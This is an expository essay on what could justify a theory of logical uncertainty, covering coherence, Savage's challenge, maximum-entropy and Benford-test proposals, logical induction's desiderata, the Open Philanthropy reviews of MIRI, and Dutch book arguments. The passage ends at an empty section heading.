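# What would justify a theory of logical uncertainty

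## Uncertainty about statements that a proof or calculation could settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity follows from what a person accepts, but which that person has not worked out. For example, the definition of pi determines its every digit, but people who know the definition still cannot say what the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many ways to assign probabilities to such statements. This is difficult because standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what they accept.

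A post on the web forum LessWrong, *logical uncertainty kind of a proposal at least*, gives a small example. A robot has ten seconds to name a digit, and it wins a cookie if the trillionth prime number ends in that digit. The robot can't find the prime in that time, but it can do better than guessing among all ten digits. A prime that large cannot end in an even digit, because it would be divisible by 2, or in 5, because it would be divisible by 5. That leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9. The four endings take equal shares of the primes in the long run, by a theorem of Dirichlet's that de la Vallée Poussin made quantitative. The shares are already nearly equal among the first hundred million primes, of which 25.000401% end in 7 (Baez 2016, *Weirdness in the Primes*). So the robot should give each of the four digits a probability of about 1/4.

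Only one of the four is possible, though. The trillionth prime is 29,996,224,275,833, according to entry *A006988* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. It ends in 3, and no random process determined that digit.

Readers of the LessWrong post argued about how this affects the 1/4. One held that a robot with no further information cannot tell this question from many others about large primes, and that across all of them a guess of 7 is right a quarter of the time. Another replied that the theorem concerns the whole sequence of primes and gives no "chances" for any one of them, and that the answer is simply 3. They mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about what the number 1/4 describes.

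If the probability describes the robot's state of knowledge, it should change when the robot learns more. Suppose the robot finds out that the prime just before the trillionth ends in 1. A later revision of *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) includes a count of the primes up to 2<sup>34</sup>, about 17 billion. After a prime ending in 1, the next prime ended in 1 only about 19% of the time, in 3 or 7 about 29% each, and in 9 about 22%. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan, who described this bias in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes* (2016), conjecture that it disappears in the limit, so it should be somewhat weaker around the trillionth prime. Still, the robot should now consider 3 or 7 more likely than 1.

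### Credence, price and coherence

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. One way to measure it is by a *betting price*, the amount at which an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is not. An agent with a credence of 1/4 in "the trillionth prime ends in 7" will trade that ticket at 0.25. The statistician Bruno de Finetti turned this into a game. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) describes it as follows. A bookie announces a price $p$ for a quantity $X$. A gambler then picks a stake $\alpha$, positive or negative, and the bookie receives $\alpha(X-p)$. The bookie cannot gain by setting the price above or below what they think $X$ is worth, because the gambler chooses the sign of $\alpha$ and so can sell if the price is too high or buy if it is too low.

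The setup also includes a theory, which is a set of axioms that the agent accepts. The usual choice is *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, which cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. PA can express claims about computer programs, and whenever a program halts, PA proves its output, because one can write out the program's steps as a proof.

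A *coherent* assignment is one that obeys the probability axioms over all sentences of the language and is certain of every theorem. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, put the definition in two conditions. A function $P$ from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent with respect to a theory $T$ if

- $P(\varphi)=1$ whenever $T$ proves $\varphi$, and
- $P(\varphi\vee\psi)=P(\varphi)+P(\psi)$ whenever $T$ proves that $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are not both true.

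$T$ proves "$\varphi$ or not $\varphi$" and proves that the two are not both true, so $P(\varphi)+P(\neg\varphi)=1$. A sentence that $T$ refutes therefore gets probability 0. The classical argument for coherence is that an agent with incoherent prices is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's prices but together lose money in every outcome considered.

A theorem usually credited to the logician Haim Gaifman shows that coherent uncertainty can be treated as uncertainty over models. A *model* of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model of PA, which also has infinitely many others containing extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers. PA's theorems are true in every model, but a sentence that PA leaves open is true in some models and false in others. According to the theorem, $P$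 is coherent with respect to $T$ exactly when there is a probability measure over models of $T$ such that, for every sentence $\varphi$, $P(\varphi)$ is the probability that $\varphi$ is true in a model drawn from that measure.

Yuan (2016) states the theorem in this form in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* and says only that he believes it is Gaifman's. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues credit Gaifman's 1964 paper, *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, with a version that uses complete consistent extensions of $T$ instead of models. Such an extension is a consistent set of sentences that contains everything $T$ proves and, for every other sentence, either that sentence or its negation. The versions are equivalent because every model makes exactly one such set true and every such set has a model.

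For the short half of the proof, Gaifman and Snir (1982) match each sentence with the set of "worlds" in which it is true. A theorem is true in all of them and so gets the whole measure, while two sentences that exclude each other are true in non-overlapping sets, whose measures add. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the other half, which constructs the random model from a coherent $P$. The construction goes through all the sentences in some fixed order. It adds each one to $T$ with a probability equal to its credence given the sentences added so far, and otherwise adds its negation. A sentence with conditional credence 0 is never added, which prevents contradictions, and in the end $T$ contains every sentence or its negation. The expected credence in any given $\varphi$ after each step equals the credence before it. Once $\varphi$ or its negation has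 been added, that credence is 1 or 0, so the finished theory must contain $\varphi$ with probability exactly $P(\varphi)$.

Yuan's example is the sentence "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove if PA is consistent. A coherent agent might assign the sentence probability 0.99, meaning that models in which it is true have 99% of the weight. If the agent later accepts the sentence, it discards the models in which the sentence is false and rescales the weights of the others, as in ordinary probabilistic learning.

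A finite calculation answers the robot's question about the last digit of the trillionth prime, so PA proves that the digit is 3, and this is true in every model of PA. A coherent agent therefore assigns probability 1 to 3 and probability 0 to every other digit, including both 7 and 2. Its probabilities cannot express what the robot knew after a few seconds of thought, that 7 is a reasonable guess and 2 is a hopeless one. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues describe coherence as the state of knowledge a reasoner would finally reach if it could think forever, and they point out that no algorithm can compute it.

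### Savage's challenge

The problem predates computer scientists' interest in it. Leonard Savage helped found the theory of personal probability, which holds that a rational person's choices fit some probability assignment of their own. His *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) considers someone who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. The theory's postulates imply acting in accordance with every logical implication of what one knows, so to comply fully, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize was worth. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether the attempt would end in paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question and called the problem entirely general, with pi as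 only one example.

Seidenfeld and colleagues trace the trouble to the way the betting game represents outcomes. Let $X$ be the sixth decimal digit of pi. That digit is 2 in every state of the world in the game, because its value is a mathematical fact. Suppose a bookie who does not know the digit announces a price of 4.5, the average of the ten possible digits. A gambler who sells at that price with a stake of 1 leaves the bookie with $2-4.5=-2.5$ in every state. The bookie can avoid a sure loss only by announcing a price of 2.

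Weighing the effort of computing against its benefits does not help much. A person deciding whether a calculation is worth the effort has to estimate how much the answer might improve the bet, which requires credences about the digit before computing it. But a coherent person is already certain of the digit, so the calculation would have no value to them.

David Corfield, who has written on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, gave a more everyday example in a comment on Yuan's post. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. It gives the right answer for a cylinder, and you are now 50% confident in it. A friend points out that it also gives the correct area of a flat ring when the height is zero. A correct formula was bound to pass this check. If you had put the probability that the formula is wrong but passes anyway at 0.1, your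 credence that it would pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and your credence in the formula should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. This update seems sensible and follows Bayes' rule, but it starts from a credence that a coherent agent could not hold. Whether the formula yields a given area at height zero is a matter of algebra, so a coherent agent would have been certain of the result beforehand and could have learned nothing from the friend.

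### Resolvable sentences and open conjectures

The statements in these examples are all *resolvable*, which means they are known in advance to be provable or refutable, for instance because a calculation that is sure to end would decide them. A statement of the last digit of the trillionth prime is resolvable, and so is a statement of the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi, although Yuan knows of nobody with the resources to compute that digit in a reasonable time. Many mathematical statements are not known to be resolvable, including the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone may prove or refute it, or it may turn out that the accepted axioms do neither.

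Some statements can be proved if they are true but may be impossible to disprove if they are false. For example, mathematicians know of only five Fermat primes, which are primes of the form $2^{2^n}+1$. If there is a sixth, a long enough search will find it. If there isn't, the search will run forever, and there may be no proof that a sixth doesn't exist.

People hold credences both about statements like "$N$ is prime" and about single conjectures, but they get them in different ways. For a large number $N$ that one hasn't checked at all, Yuan gives $1/\ln N$ as a reasonable credence that $N$ is prime. Near the size of the trillionth prime, this is about 1 in 31. Noticing that $N$ ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 raises it to about 1 in 12, because all primes of that size end in one of those digits and only four-tenths of numbers do. Anyone can test these figures by counting the primes among a few thousand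 numbers of that size. Credences about a single conjecture can't be tested this way. Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about three-dimensional spaces. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston fitted it into a broader conjecture and found evidence for that one, after which they came to believe both. Their change of mind looks reasonable even without such a test.

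The difference between resolvable sentences and open conjectures matters for any argument that rests on bets. A bet on a resolvable sentence is settled once somebody does the calculation, but a bet on an open conjecture may never be settled, and it is not obvious what a price for it commits anyone to. Some theories still cover both kinds of sentence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), for example, assigns probabilities to every sentence in the language of PA, including the twin prime conjecture and statements about the outputs of long-running computations.

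### Logical priors and fast predictions

"Assigning probabilities to mathematics" can also mean two things. One is choosing a *logical prior*, an assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences that doesn't yet take into account the results of proof search. People usually want a logical prior to be coherent, at least in the limit, and are interested largely in the probabilities it assigns to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

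The other job is prediction under a time limit, where a quick function $p$ guesses the values of a function $f$ that takes long to compute. In the robot's case, $f(n)$ is the last digit of the $n$th prime, and a simple $p$ gives probability 1/4 to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses this job when it describes a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. Coherence is no use as a target here, because PA settles every value of $f$.

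A computer could approach a coherent prior step by step without making good predictions along the way. *Inductive Coherence* shows that a procedure can give a theorem any probability until it finds the proof, then switch to 1, and still converge to a coherent assignment. Its probabilities for the last digit of the trillionth prime would then be worthless until it calculated the digit. Conversely, a method that predicts the last digits of primes well gives no guidance on the twin prime conjecture. How coherence in the limit and good prediction should fit together is an open problem.

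The proposal in the LessWrong post belongs to the second job. Its robot starts by giving every sentence a probability of 1/2. As it proves logical relations between sentences, it spreads its probability evenly over the combinations of truth values it has not yet excluded. When it has proved only that exactly one of the ten digits is the last digit of the trillionth prime, it gives each digit 1/10, including 2. A rival scheme based on a table of known primes gives 1/4 to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. A third might always give 3 a probability of 1. The third scheme does best on the trillionth prime, which ends in 3, but it is wrong about three times in four on primes in general. Judging the table to be the best of the three relies on having many similar questions to count over, and the twin prime conjecture has none. If two schemes assign different probabilities to the same mathematical statements,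 what would show that one of them is right?

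## What trying out proposals can and cannot show

One answer is to try the schemes on many mathematical statements and keep whichever does best. Another is to look for a general reason why a reasoner should use one scheme rather than the others. Both came up in a short exchange on LessWrong in January 2014.

In *Foundations of Probability*, Manfred (2014) argued that a robot should use probabilities even when it bets on mathematics. Manfred is the forum name of Charlie Steiner, who also wrote the post about the robot and the cookie. He claimed, in about a sentence each, that four standard arguments for using probabilities apply to a robot betting on the last digit of an enormous prime. The robot has preferences, so a bookie could sell it a Dutch book. Its reward depends on the answer and it should act consistently, so Savage's theorem applies. Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability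 from conditions on degrees of plausibility, applies if the robot can make combined bets on mathematics and dice. Kolmogorov's axioms, the usual mathematical basis for probability, seem to hold as well.

Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, replied that people often accept Savage's axioms because they sound like common sense, but should check them in detail. He gave the example of a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed the first of two intersections. Savage's theory treats the state of the world as independent of what the agent does, but the driver is at the second intersection only if he drove straight on at the first, so the axioms don't apply. Wei Dai said the post had done too little to show that probabilities are right for mathematics, but he did not claim that they are wrong. He wrote that people could also "just try various methods and see what works out in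 the end". Manfred rewrote the passage on Savage and agreed that he had not yet made the case.

The four arguments would not settle which probabilities to use even if they did apply. Manfred pointed out that they require the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to 1, but allow a probability of 0.5 or 0.99999 for heads. For the last digit of a prime, however, coherence allows only one answer, which the robot has no time to find.

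Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, not only methods that work. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, compares it to ordinary probability theory, which helps people analyse and understand their algorithms for handling uncertainty about the physical world. He wanted a theory that would do the same for uncertainty about long-running computations, conjectures and logical facts. His motive was the safety of advanced AI, because he doubted that anyone could make such systems reliable without a principled understanding of how they reason. But someone can understand how a system arrives at its probabilities without having a reason to think they are right, as one of Manfred's own proposals shows.

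### Limited deduction and maximum entropy

*logical uncertainty kind of a proposal at least* proposes that a robot with limited time should have the same probabilities as an imaginary reasoner who can do any calculation with probabilities but can deduce only a few theorems. The robot starts by deducing. It translates "A implies B" into the equation $P(A\wedge B)=P(A)$, so when $A$ has probability 1, $B$ must too. When its time runs out, it stops making such translations and treats every unproved statement as a string of symbols about which it knows only the relations it has already proved.

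The robot then fills in the missing probabilities by choosing the distribution with *maximum entropy*. The entropy of a list of probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$ is $-\sum p_i \log p_i$, and it is largest when all of them are equal. The robot's theorems only rule out combinations of truth values, so it treats the remaining ones as equally likely. Manfred's reason for maximizing entropy is that the robot should not make up information.

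His example has three statements, A, B and C, exactly one of which is true. The robot learns this in four steps.

| What the robot has just proved | Combinations left | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| At least one of the three is true | 7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
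| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At the start, A is true in four of the eight combinations. The first theorem removes the combination in which all three statements are false, which leaves A true in four out of seven. The theorem about A and B removes two combinations in which A is true, and the theorem about A and C removes one more, so A is true in one of the remaining four. The last theorem doesn't mention A, but it raises A's probability from 1/4 to 1/3 because it removes a combination in which A is false.

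The final 1/3 looks reasonable, but the intermediate probabilities depend on the order in which the robot proves its theorems. If it had proved the theorem about B and C second, followed by those about A and B and about A and C, the probability of A would have gone from 4/7 to 3/5, then 1/2, then 1/3. Nothing about A itself explains why its probability after two theorems is 3/5 in this order and 2/5 in the original one.

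The effect is much larger with ten digits. Suppose the robot proves that at least one of the ten answers is right, and then that the answer 3 excludes each of the other nine. Only one of the 512 remaining combinations makes 3 the answer, so the robot gives 3 a probability of 1/512 and every other digit a probability of 1/2. If its ten seconds end there, it will choose a digit other than 3, even though 3 is correct. As an exercise, Manfred asked his readers whether proving another theorem can make the right answer less probable. This case shows that it can, even when every theorem is true and relevant.

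Neither accuracy nor frequency justifies giving A a probability of 1/4 after the third theorem. A is either true or false, so the most accurate probability would be 1 or 0. If someone collected many sets of three statements with exactly one true statement in each, and labelled them A, B and C at random, A would be true a third of the time. The frequency would be 1/4 only if all four remaining combinations came up equally often, but the one in which B and C are both true never comes up.

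One can still say that 1/4 is right because it follows from maximum entropy and the three theorems, but then it is only as good as the rule. Manfred himself concludes only that the robot should use these probabilities if having limited resources is like having a limited ability to deduce. Playing the cookie game many times would show how many cookies one wins by following the rule, but not whether the rule gives the right probabilities to other kinds of statements.

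### The Benford test

Some researchers have tried to define a test that any good scheme should pass. A single provable or refutable statement makes a poor test, because any program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually get it right. The forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* therefore proposes asking the program harder questions as it gets more time, such as about later digits of pi, and checking what its answers tend toward.

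*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) describes a test based on the first digits of an extremely fast-growing sequence, whose $n$th term is $3\uparrow^n 3$. The first term is $3^3=27$, and the second is $3^{27}$, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of powers, $3^{3^{3^{\cdots}}}$, with about 7.6 trillion threes, and its first digit will probably never be known. A program passes the test if it runs within a set time limit and the probabilities it assigns to the statements "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$ is a 1" converge to $\log_{10} 2$, about 0.301, as $n$ grows.

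The target comes from Benford's law, by which the first digit is $d$ with frequency $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$ in many collections of numbers. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. A power $3^k$ begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of $k\log_{10}3$ is less than $\log_{10}2$. Because $\log_{10}3$ is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as $k$ increases, so the proportion below $\log_{10}2$ approaches $\log_{10}2$. The test sequence contains only powers of 3, but it skips almost all of them, and nobody has proved that the terms it includes follow the law.

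Even if 0.301 is the correct frequency in the Benford test, it is the best available answer only if there is no shortcut for deciding the individual statements. The simpler statements "$3^n$ ends in a 1" do have a shortcut. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the order 3, 9, 7, 1, so a quarter of these statements are true. But 1/4 would be a poor probability for any of them, because checking whether $n$ is divisible by 4 quickly gives the answer.

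Garrabrant and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take any program $W$ that quickly picks out some of the statements in a sequence, and let $r(m,W)$ be the proportion of provable statements among the first $m$ that it picks. The sequence is an *irreducible pattern* with probability $p$ if there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|r(m,W)-p| < \frac{c\,k(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

for every such program and every $m$ from 3 up to the number of statements that it picks, where $k(W)$ is the length of the program in bits. All the statements in the sequence must be provable or refutable, and a program must be able to recognise them quickly. The limit on the right shrinks about as fast as it can without excluding a sequence of real coin flips. The authors assume that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability $\log_{10}2$, but they don't prove it.

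They also point out that a program can pass the Benford test by having the number 0.301 written into it. To rule this out, they define a *generalized* Benford test, which requires a program to converge to the right probability on every irreducible pattern, and they give an algorithm that passes. For each candidate probability, the algorithm considers short programs $Y$ that pick out a class of statements containing the one in question. For each $Y$, it looks for another short program $X$ such that the proportion of provable statements among those that both programs pick is close to the candidate. It scores each candidate by the $Y$ for which this works least well, and returns the candidate with the best score. In effect, it looks for a simple class of similar statements in which the proportion of provable statements stays about the same when any other simple classification is used to narrow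 the class.

This is an achievement because nobody tells the algorithm which patterns to expect. But the result concerns only the limit, so the algorithm would still pass if someone changed it to give probability 1 to each of the first billion statements. The test also doesn't constrain the probabilities of statements that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, and the authors were unsure whether their algorithm's probabilities for such statements converge. They left open whether any program could pass the generalized test while its probabilities approached a coherent assignment.

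The Benford test also differs from an ordinary trial because nobody can look up the first digits and count how often they are 1. The target of 0.301 rests on a conjecture about the sequence and on the view that, when there is no usable pattern, a statement's probability should equal how often similar statements are true. A program that passes assigns probabilities consistent with this view, but its success gives no independent reason to believe the view.

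### Lists of desiderata

A scheme might look better supported if it met many different requirements at once. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve desirable features for reasoning under logical uncertainty.

| Desideratum | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Computable approximability | A program can compute the probabilities and refine them over time |
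| Coherence in the limit | The probabilities approach a coherent assignment |
| Approximate coherence | The probabilities are roughly consistent along the way |
| Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, a statement's probability matches the rate at which similar statements are true |
| Calibration | About 70% of the statements with probability 0.7 are true, and likewise for other values |
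| Non-dogmatism | No statement has an extreme probability without a basis in proof |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list has a probability above 0 |
| Universal inductivity | Given enough time, the reasoner predicts sequences about as well as any computable method |
| Approximate Bayesianism | The reasoner has conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' rule |
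| Self-knowledge | A reasoner who knows something also knows that they know it |
| Self-trust | The reasoner expects their later probabilities to be more accurate than their present ones |
| Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice |

Some items on the list are easy to meet on their own. A scheme that gives every statement a probability of 1/2 is useless, but it is perfectly calibrated on any collection that contains the negation of each of its statements, because exactly half of such a collection is true. Manfred's robot is hardly dogmatic, since it gives probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements its theorems prove or disprove, but it doesn't learn statistical patterns. It could calculate the last digits of a million primes and draw no conclusion about the last digit of the next prime. Meeting the whole list helps justify a scheme only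 if the items together exclude the bad schemes, and no one has a way to check that the list is complete.

There is also a risk that Garrabrant and colleagues, who drew up the list, fitted it to their own scheme, the logical inductor, which meets all twelve items. But they took most of the items from earlier writers. They trace non-dogmatism to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, approximate coherence to the statistician I. J. Good and self-knowledge to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, all of whom wrote decades before logical inductors existed.

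But the authors still chose which items to include. None of the twelve sets a time by which the probabilities must be good, and none requires that people can follow how the reasoner changes its mind. The authors acknowledge that the way their logical inductor updates its probabilities is "not very transparent". Several items also contain loose words such as "similar", "approximately" and "in practice", so whoever makes them exact can choose a version that a favoured scheme meets. For inexploitability, the authors' exact version is the definition of a logical inductor, so any logical inductor meets that item automatically.

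Garrabrant and colleagues' best answer is that they designed logical inductors to meet only two of the twelve desiderata, computability and inexploitability, and that the other ten follow as theorems. This is stronger evidence than a scheme with twelve separate parts could offer, since someone can always add a part to satisfy one more desideratum. It shows that the desiderata fit together and that one condition on betting captures much of what people wanted. But *Logical Induction* describes the desiderata as "intuitive", and the case is no stronger than those intuitions. A scheme that assigns probabilities in an orderly way will not persuade someone who doubts that a single conjecture should have a probability at all.

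### Why tests may not be enough

One reason to want a general principle is that finite tests leave other statements open. Two schemes can give the same probabilities to every statement that anyone has checked and still disagree about the twin prime conjecture. A good record on checked statements seems to be enough reason to trust a scheme on the last digits of primes, just as people trust a weather forecaster with a good record about tomorrow. It is a weaker reason to trust a scheme on open conjectures. One could score schemes on conjectures that mathematicians have since proved or refuted, but these may have been easier than the ones still open. One would also have to decide whether the Poincaré conjecture and the twin prime conjecture are questions of the same kind.

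The choice of test statements then needs a defence. If one scheme does better on digits and another on conjectures, their total scores depend on how many of each the test contains. A person who knows what the scheme is for can easily choose the mix. The robot only has to name last digits of primes, so they should test it on those. Wei Dai's suggestion is most convincing in such cases, where it is clear what "works" means. A scheme that assigns a probability to every sentence in the language of PA has no such purpose to determine the mix, and scoring well on one mix does not show that it was the right one.

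Finally, a failed test doesn't show what to change. When Manfred's robot gives the right digit a probability of 1/512, the cause could be maximum entropy, the order in which the robot looks for theorems, or the rule that lets it stop halfway through a group of related theorems. Each repair would give different probabilities for other statements.

Soares describes a real case of this kind. A MIRI paper had studied how to predict computations whose results arrive after long delays, and a reviewer asked why it didn't use a standard method that combines several predictors and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. Soares replied that this method fails on an example in the paper. The example involves fair coins, and whichever way a coin lands, the method becomes nearly certain that later results will go the same way. The method still fails if the weights fade with time, which is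 the natural repair.

These points support the view that tests alone can't justify a scheme for all mathematical statements, because something has to connect the tested statements to the rest. But they don't show that a principle can do without tests. Particular cases can count decisively against a principle even when no number of them could establish one. For example, coherence is a very clear and general principle, but a single question about the last digit of a prime shows that it gives a time-limited robot no usable guidance.

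### The reviewers' doubts

The reviewers Soares was answering doubted that the available theory was the right kind. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was deciding whether to fund MIRI and asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to assess some of MIRI's recent results, most of which were about logical uncertainty.

One of the advisers, reviewing *Inductive Coherence*, objected to its focus on what happens in the limit and wanted to know whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not". A guarantee about the limit allows a program to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. Conversely, a program might miss some patterns forever and still be safe to use, if it gave reasonable probabilities to what it couldn't prove. The adviser preferred work such as the repair of Q-learning, a common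 method for training programs by reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good its options are, developed a version that corrects this, and showed that it performed better.

An outside reviewer of the same paper wanted natural examples where the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Another objection was that a program that works through all possible proofs would take far too long to reach reasonable probabilities.

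Soares agreed that the lack of natural examples was a weakness and that work like the repair of Q-learning was valuable, though he thought other researchers were already well placed to do it. He did not accept that slowness counted against the theory. He wrote that MIRI was looking for a version of ideal reasoning that covers the outputs of programs, not for practical algorithms. The existing ideals of that kind were not computable at all, so even an algorithm too slow to use was progress.

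This answers the complaint about speed better than the complaint about limits. An ideal can guide people who will never reach it, as ordinary probability theory often does. But a theorem about the limit doesn't constrain any particular answer, and a robot with ten seconds to name a digit needs a standard for the probabilities it has when time runs out.

Some of the disagreement was about what to expect from AI, not about mathematics. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an adviser assessing a different paper, on a formal system that reasons about its own proofs, expected people to train AI systems to reason well without highly principled methods, which would make the systems' reliability "ultimately an empirical question". Soares also thought it likely that the first very capable systems would lack a principled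 basis, but he was more worried about the consequences. Open Philanthropy concluded that the work it had reviewed was technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, and it made a smaller grant than it had considered. It was judging progress and usefulness, which does not settle whether any particular scheme gives the right probabilities. It also reached this conclusion before MIRI had written up its result on logical induction, and the outside academics did not see that result.

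### How people find a scheme and what justifies it

The history of logical induction raises another doubt about principles. Garrabrant and colleagues present logical induction as a weakened form of the Dutch book argument, in which only traders with limited computing power try to exploit the reasoner. But a commenter on a forum post about extending Dutch book arguments to decision theory did not think that Dutch books had led to the invention of logical inductors. The commenter suggested that people can perhaps find a formal justification for any theory once they have it.

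The commenter was almost certainly Scott Garrabrant, first author on *Logical Induction*. He writes as one of the people who developed the theory, and the post's sequel, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, refers to "Scott's comment". In the same comment, he said that he did not stand behind this objection very much, and he allowed that weakening the Dutch book argument had helped because logical uncertainty is about probability theory with limited resources. The post's author replied that an idea can be valuable without having produced the result it explains. In machine learning, for example, the theory that explained why one kind of classifier works later helped people invent other algorithms.

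Soares's account of the discovery fits the comment. MIRI had one method that respected known logical relations between statements and another that learned from observed patterns, such as the frequencies of digits in pi. The simple versions of the two did not work together, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. On this account, the researchers found logical induction largely by trying to meet several requirements at once.

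None of this counts against the betting argument as a justification. A mathematician may guess a theorem from examples and prove it later, and the proof is no weaker for coming later. Similarly, a person could find a scheme by trial and error and then discover a good reason to use it, or carefully derive one from a principle that turns out to be mistaken.

The history does affect how impressive the list of desiderata should seem. The researchers were looking for a scheme that was coherent in the limit and learned patterns, and would probably have kept looking if this one had lacked those features. Their appearance is therefore less striking than it would be if the researchers had thought only about computability and betting. The theorems still show that the betting condition implies the other requirements, but they don't show that a reasoner has to accept the betting condition. Showing that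 requires an argument that starts from the bets themselves.

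## The dominance argument for coherent betting odds

The argument from bets is easiest to follow for ordinary events. Let A be the statement that it will rain in London tomorrow, and suppose an agent's betting price is 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and also 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is false. The agent will buy both tickets for 1.20 and get back 1, so it loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. Declining both tickets costs nothing, so declining *dominates* buying, meaning it is better in every outcome considered.

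The agent also loses money if its prices are too low. If both prices are 0.4, an opponent can buy both tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1. Such a trade is possible unless the two prices add up to 1.

Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the brief mention led to considerable confusion about what he meant to show. De Finetti developed the idea in the 1930s. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides these arguments into three premises, the second of which is always a mathematical theorem. Philosophers mostly accept the theorem and argue about how prices relate to beliefs and why a loss that may never happen should matter.

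### The theorem and its converse

Suppose there is a list of possible outcomes, and every statement is either true or false in each of them. The *Dutch book theorem* is that an agent is open to a sure loss if their prices break any of three rules:

- No price is negative.
- A statement that is true in every outcome has a price of 1.
- If A and B are never true together, the price of "A or B" is the price of A plus the price of B.

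The first two rules are quick to prove. An agent with a price of −0.1 will pay an opponent 0.1 to take a ticket, and must pay another 1 if the statement is true. If the agent's price for a statement that is certain to be true is 0.9, the opponent buys the ticket and collects 1, and if the price is 1.1, the opponent sells the agent the ticket.

For the third rule, let A be "the home team wins" and B be "the match is a draw", with prices $a$ and $b$. Let $c$ be the price of "A or B".

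| Outcome | Tickets on A and on B pay, together | Ticket on "A or B" pays |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1 | 1 |
| Draw | 1 | 1 |
| Away win | 0 | 0 |

The pair of tickets and the single ticket pay the same amount in every outcome. If $c$ is less than $a+b$, an opponent sells the agent the pair for $a+b$ and buys the single ticket from the agent for $c$. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses $a+b-c$. If $c$ is greater than $a+b$, the opponent sells the single ticket and buys the pair, and the agent loses $c-a-b$. For example, if an agent's prices are 0.3 for a home win and 0.2 for a draw, the only safe price for "a home win or a draw" is 0.5. At 0.4 or 0.6, the agent loses 0.1.

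This shows that incoherent prices allow a sure loss, but it would be a poor reason to have coherent prices if they allowed one too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that they do not. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, put the two results together. An agent posts prices $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for statements $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n$, and an opponent chooses a stake $\rho_i$, positive or negative, for each. Let $v(\varphi_i)$ be 1 if $\varphi_i$ is true and 0 if it is false. The agent's total gain is

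$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,(a_i-v(\varphi_i)).$$

The opponent can choose stakes that make this negative in every outcome if and only if no probability function agrees with the prices.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that the converse can be proved by considering expectations. Suppose that the prices agree with a probability function $P$, and average the agent's gain over all the outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability. The average of $v(\varphi_i)$ is $P(\varphi_i)$, which equals $a_i$, so every term in the sum averages to zero. If the agent lost money in every outcome, the average gain would be negative, so there must be at least one outcome in which the agent doesn't lose.

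The result covers a finite set of bets at a single time. Someone with coherent prices today can still accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss if they have a bad rule for changing their prices tomorrow.

### Accuracy instead of money

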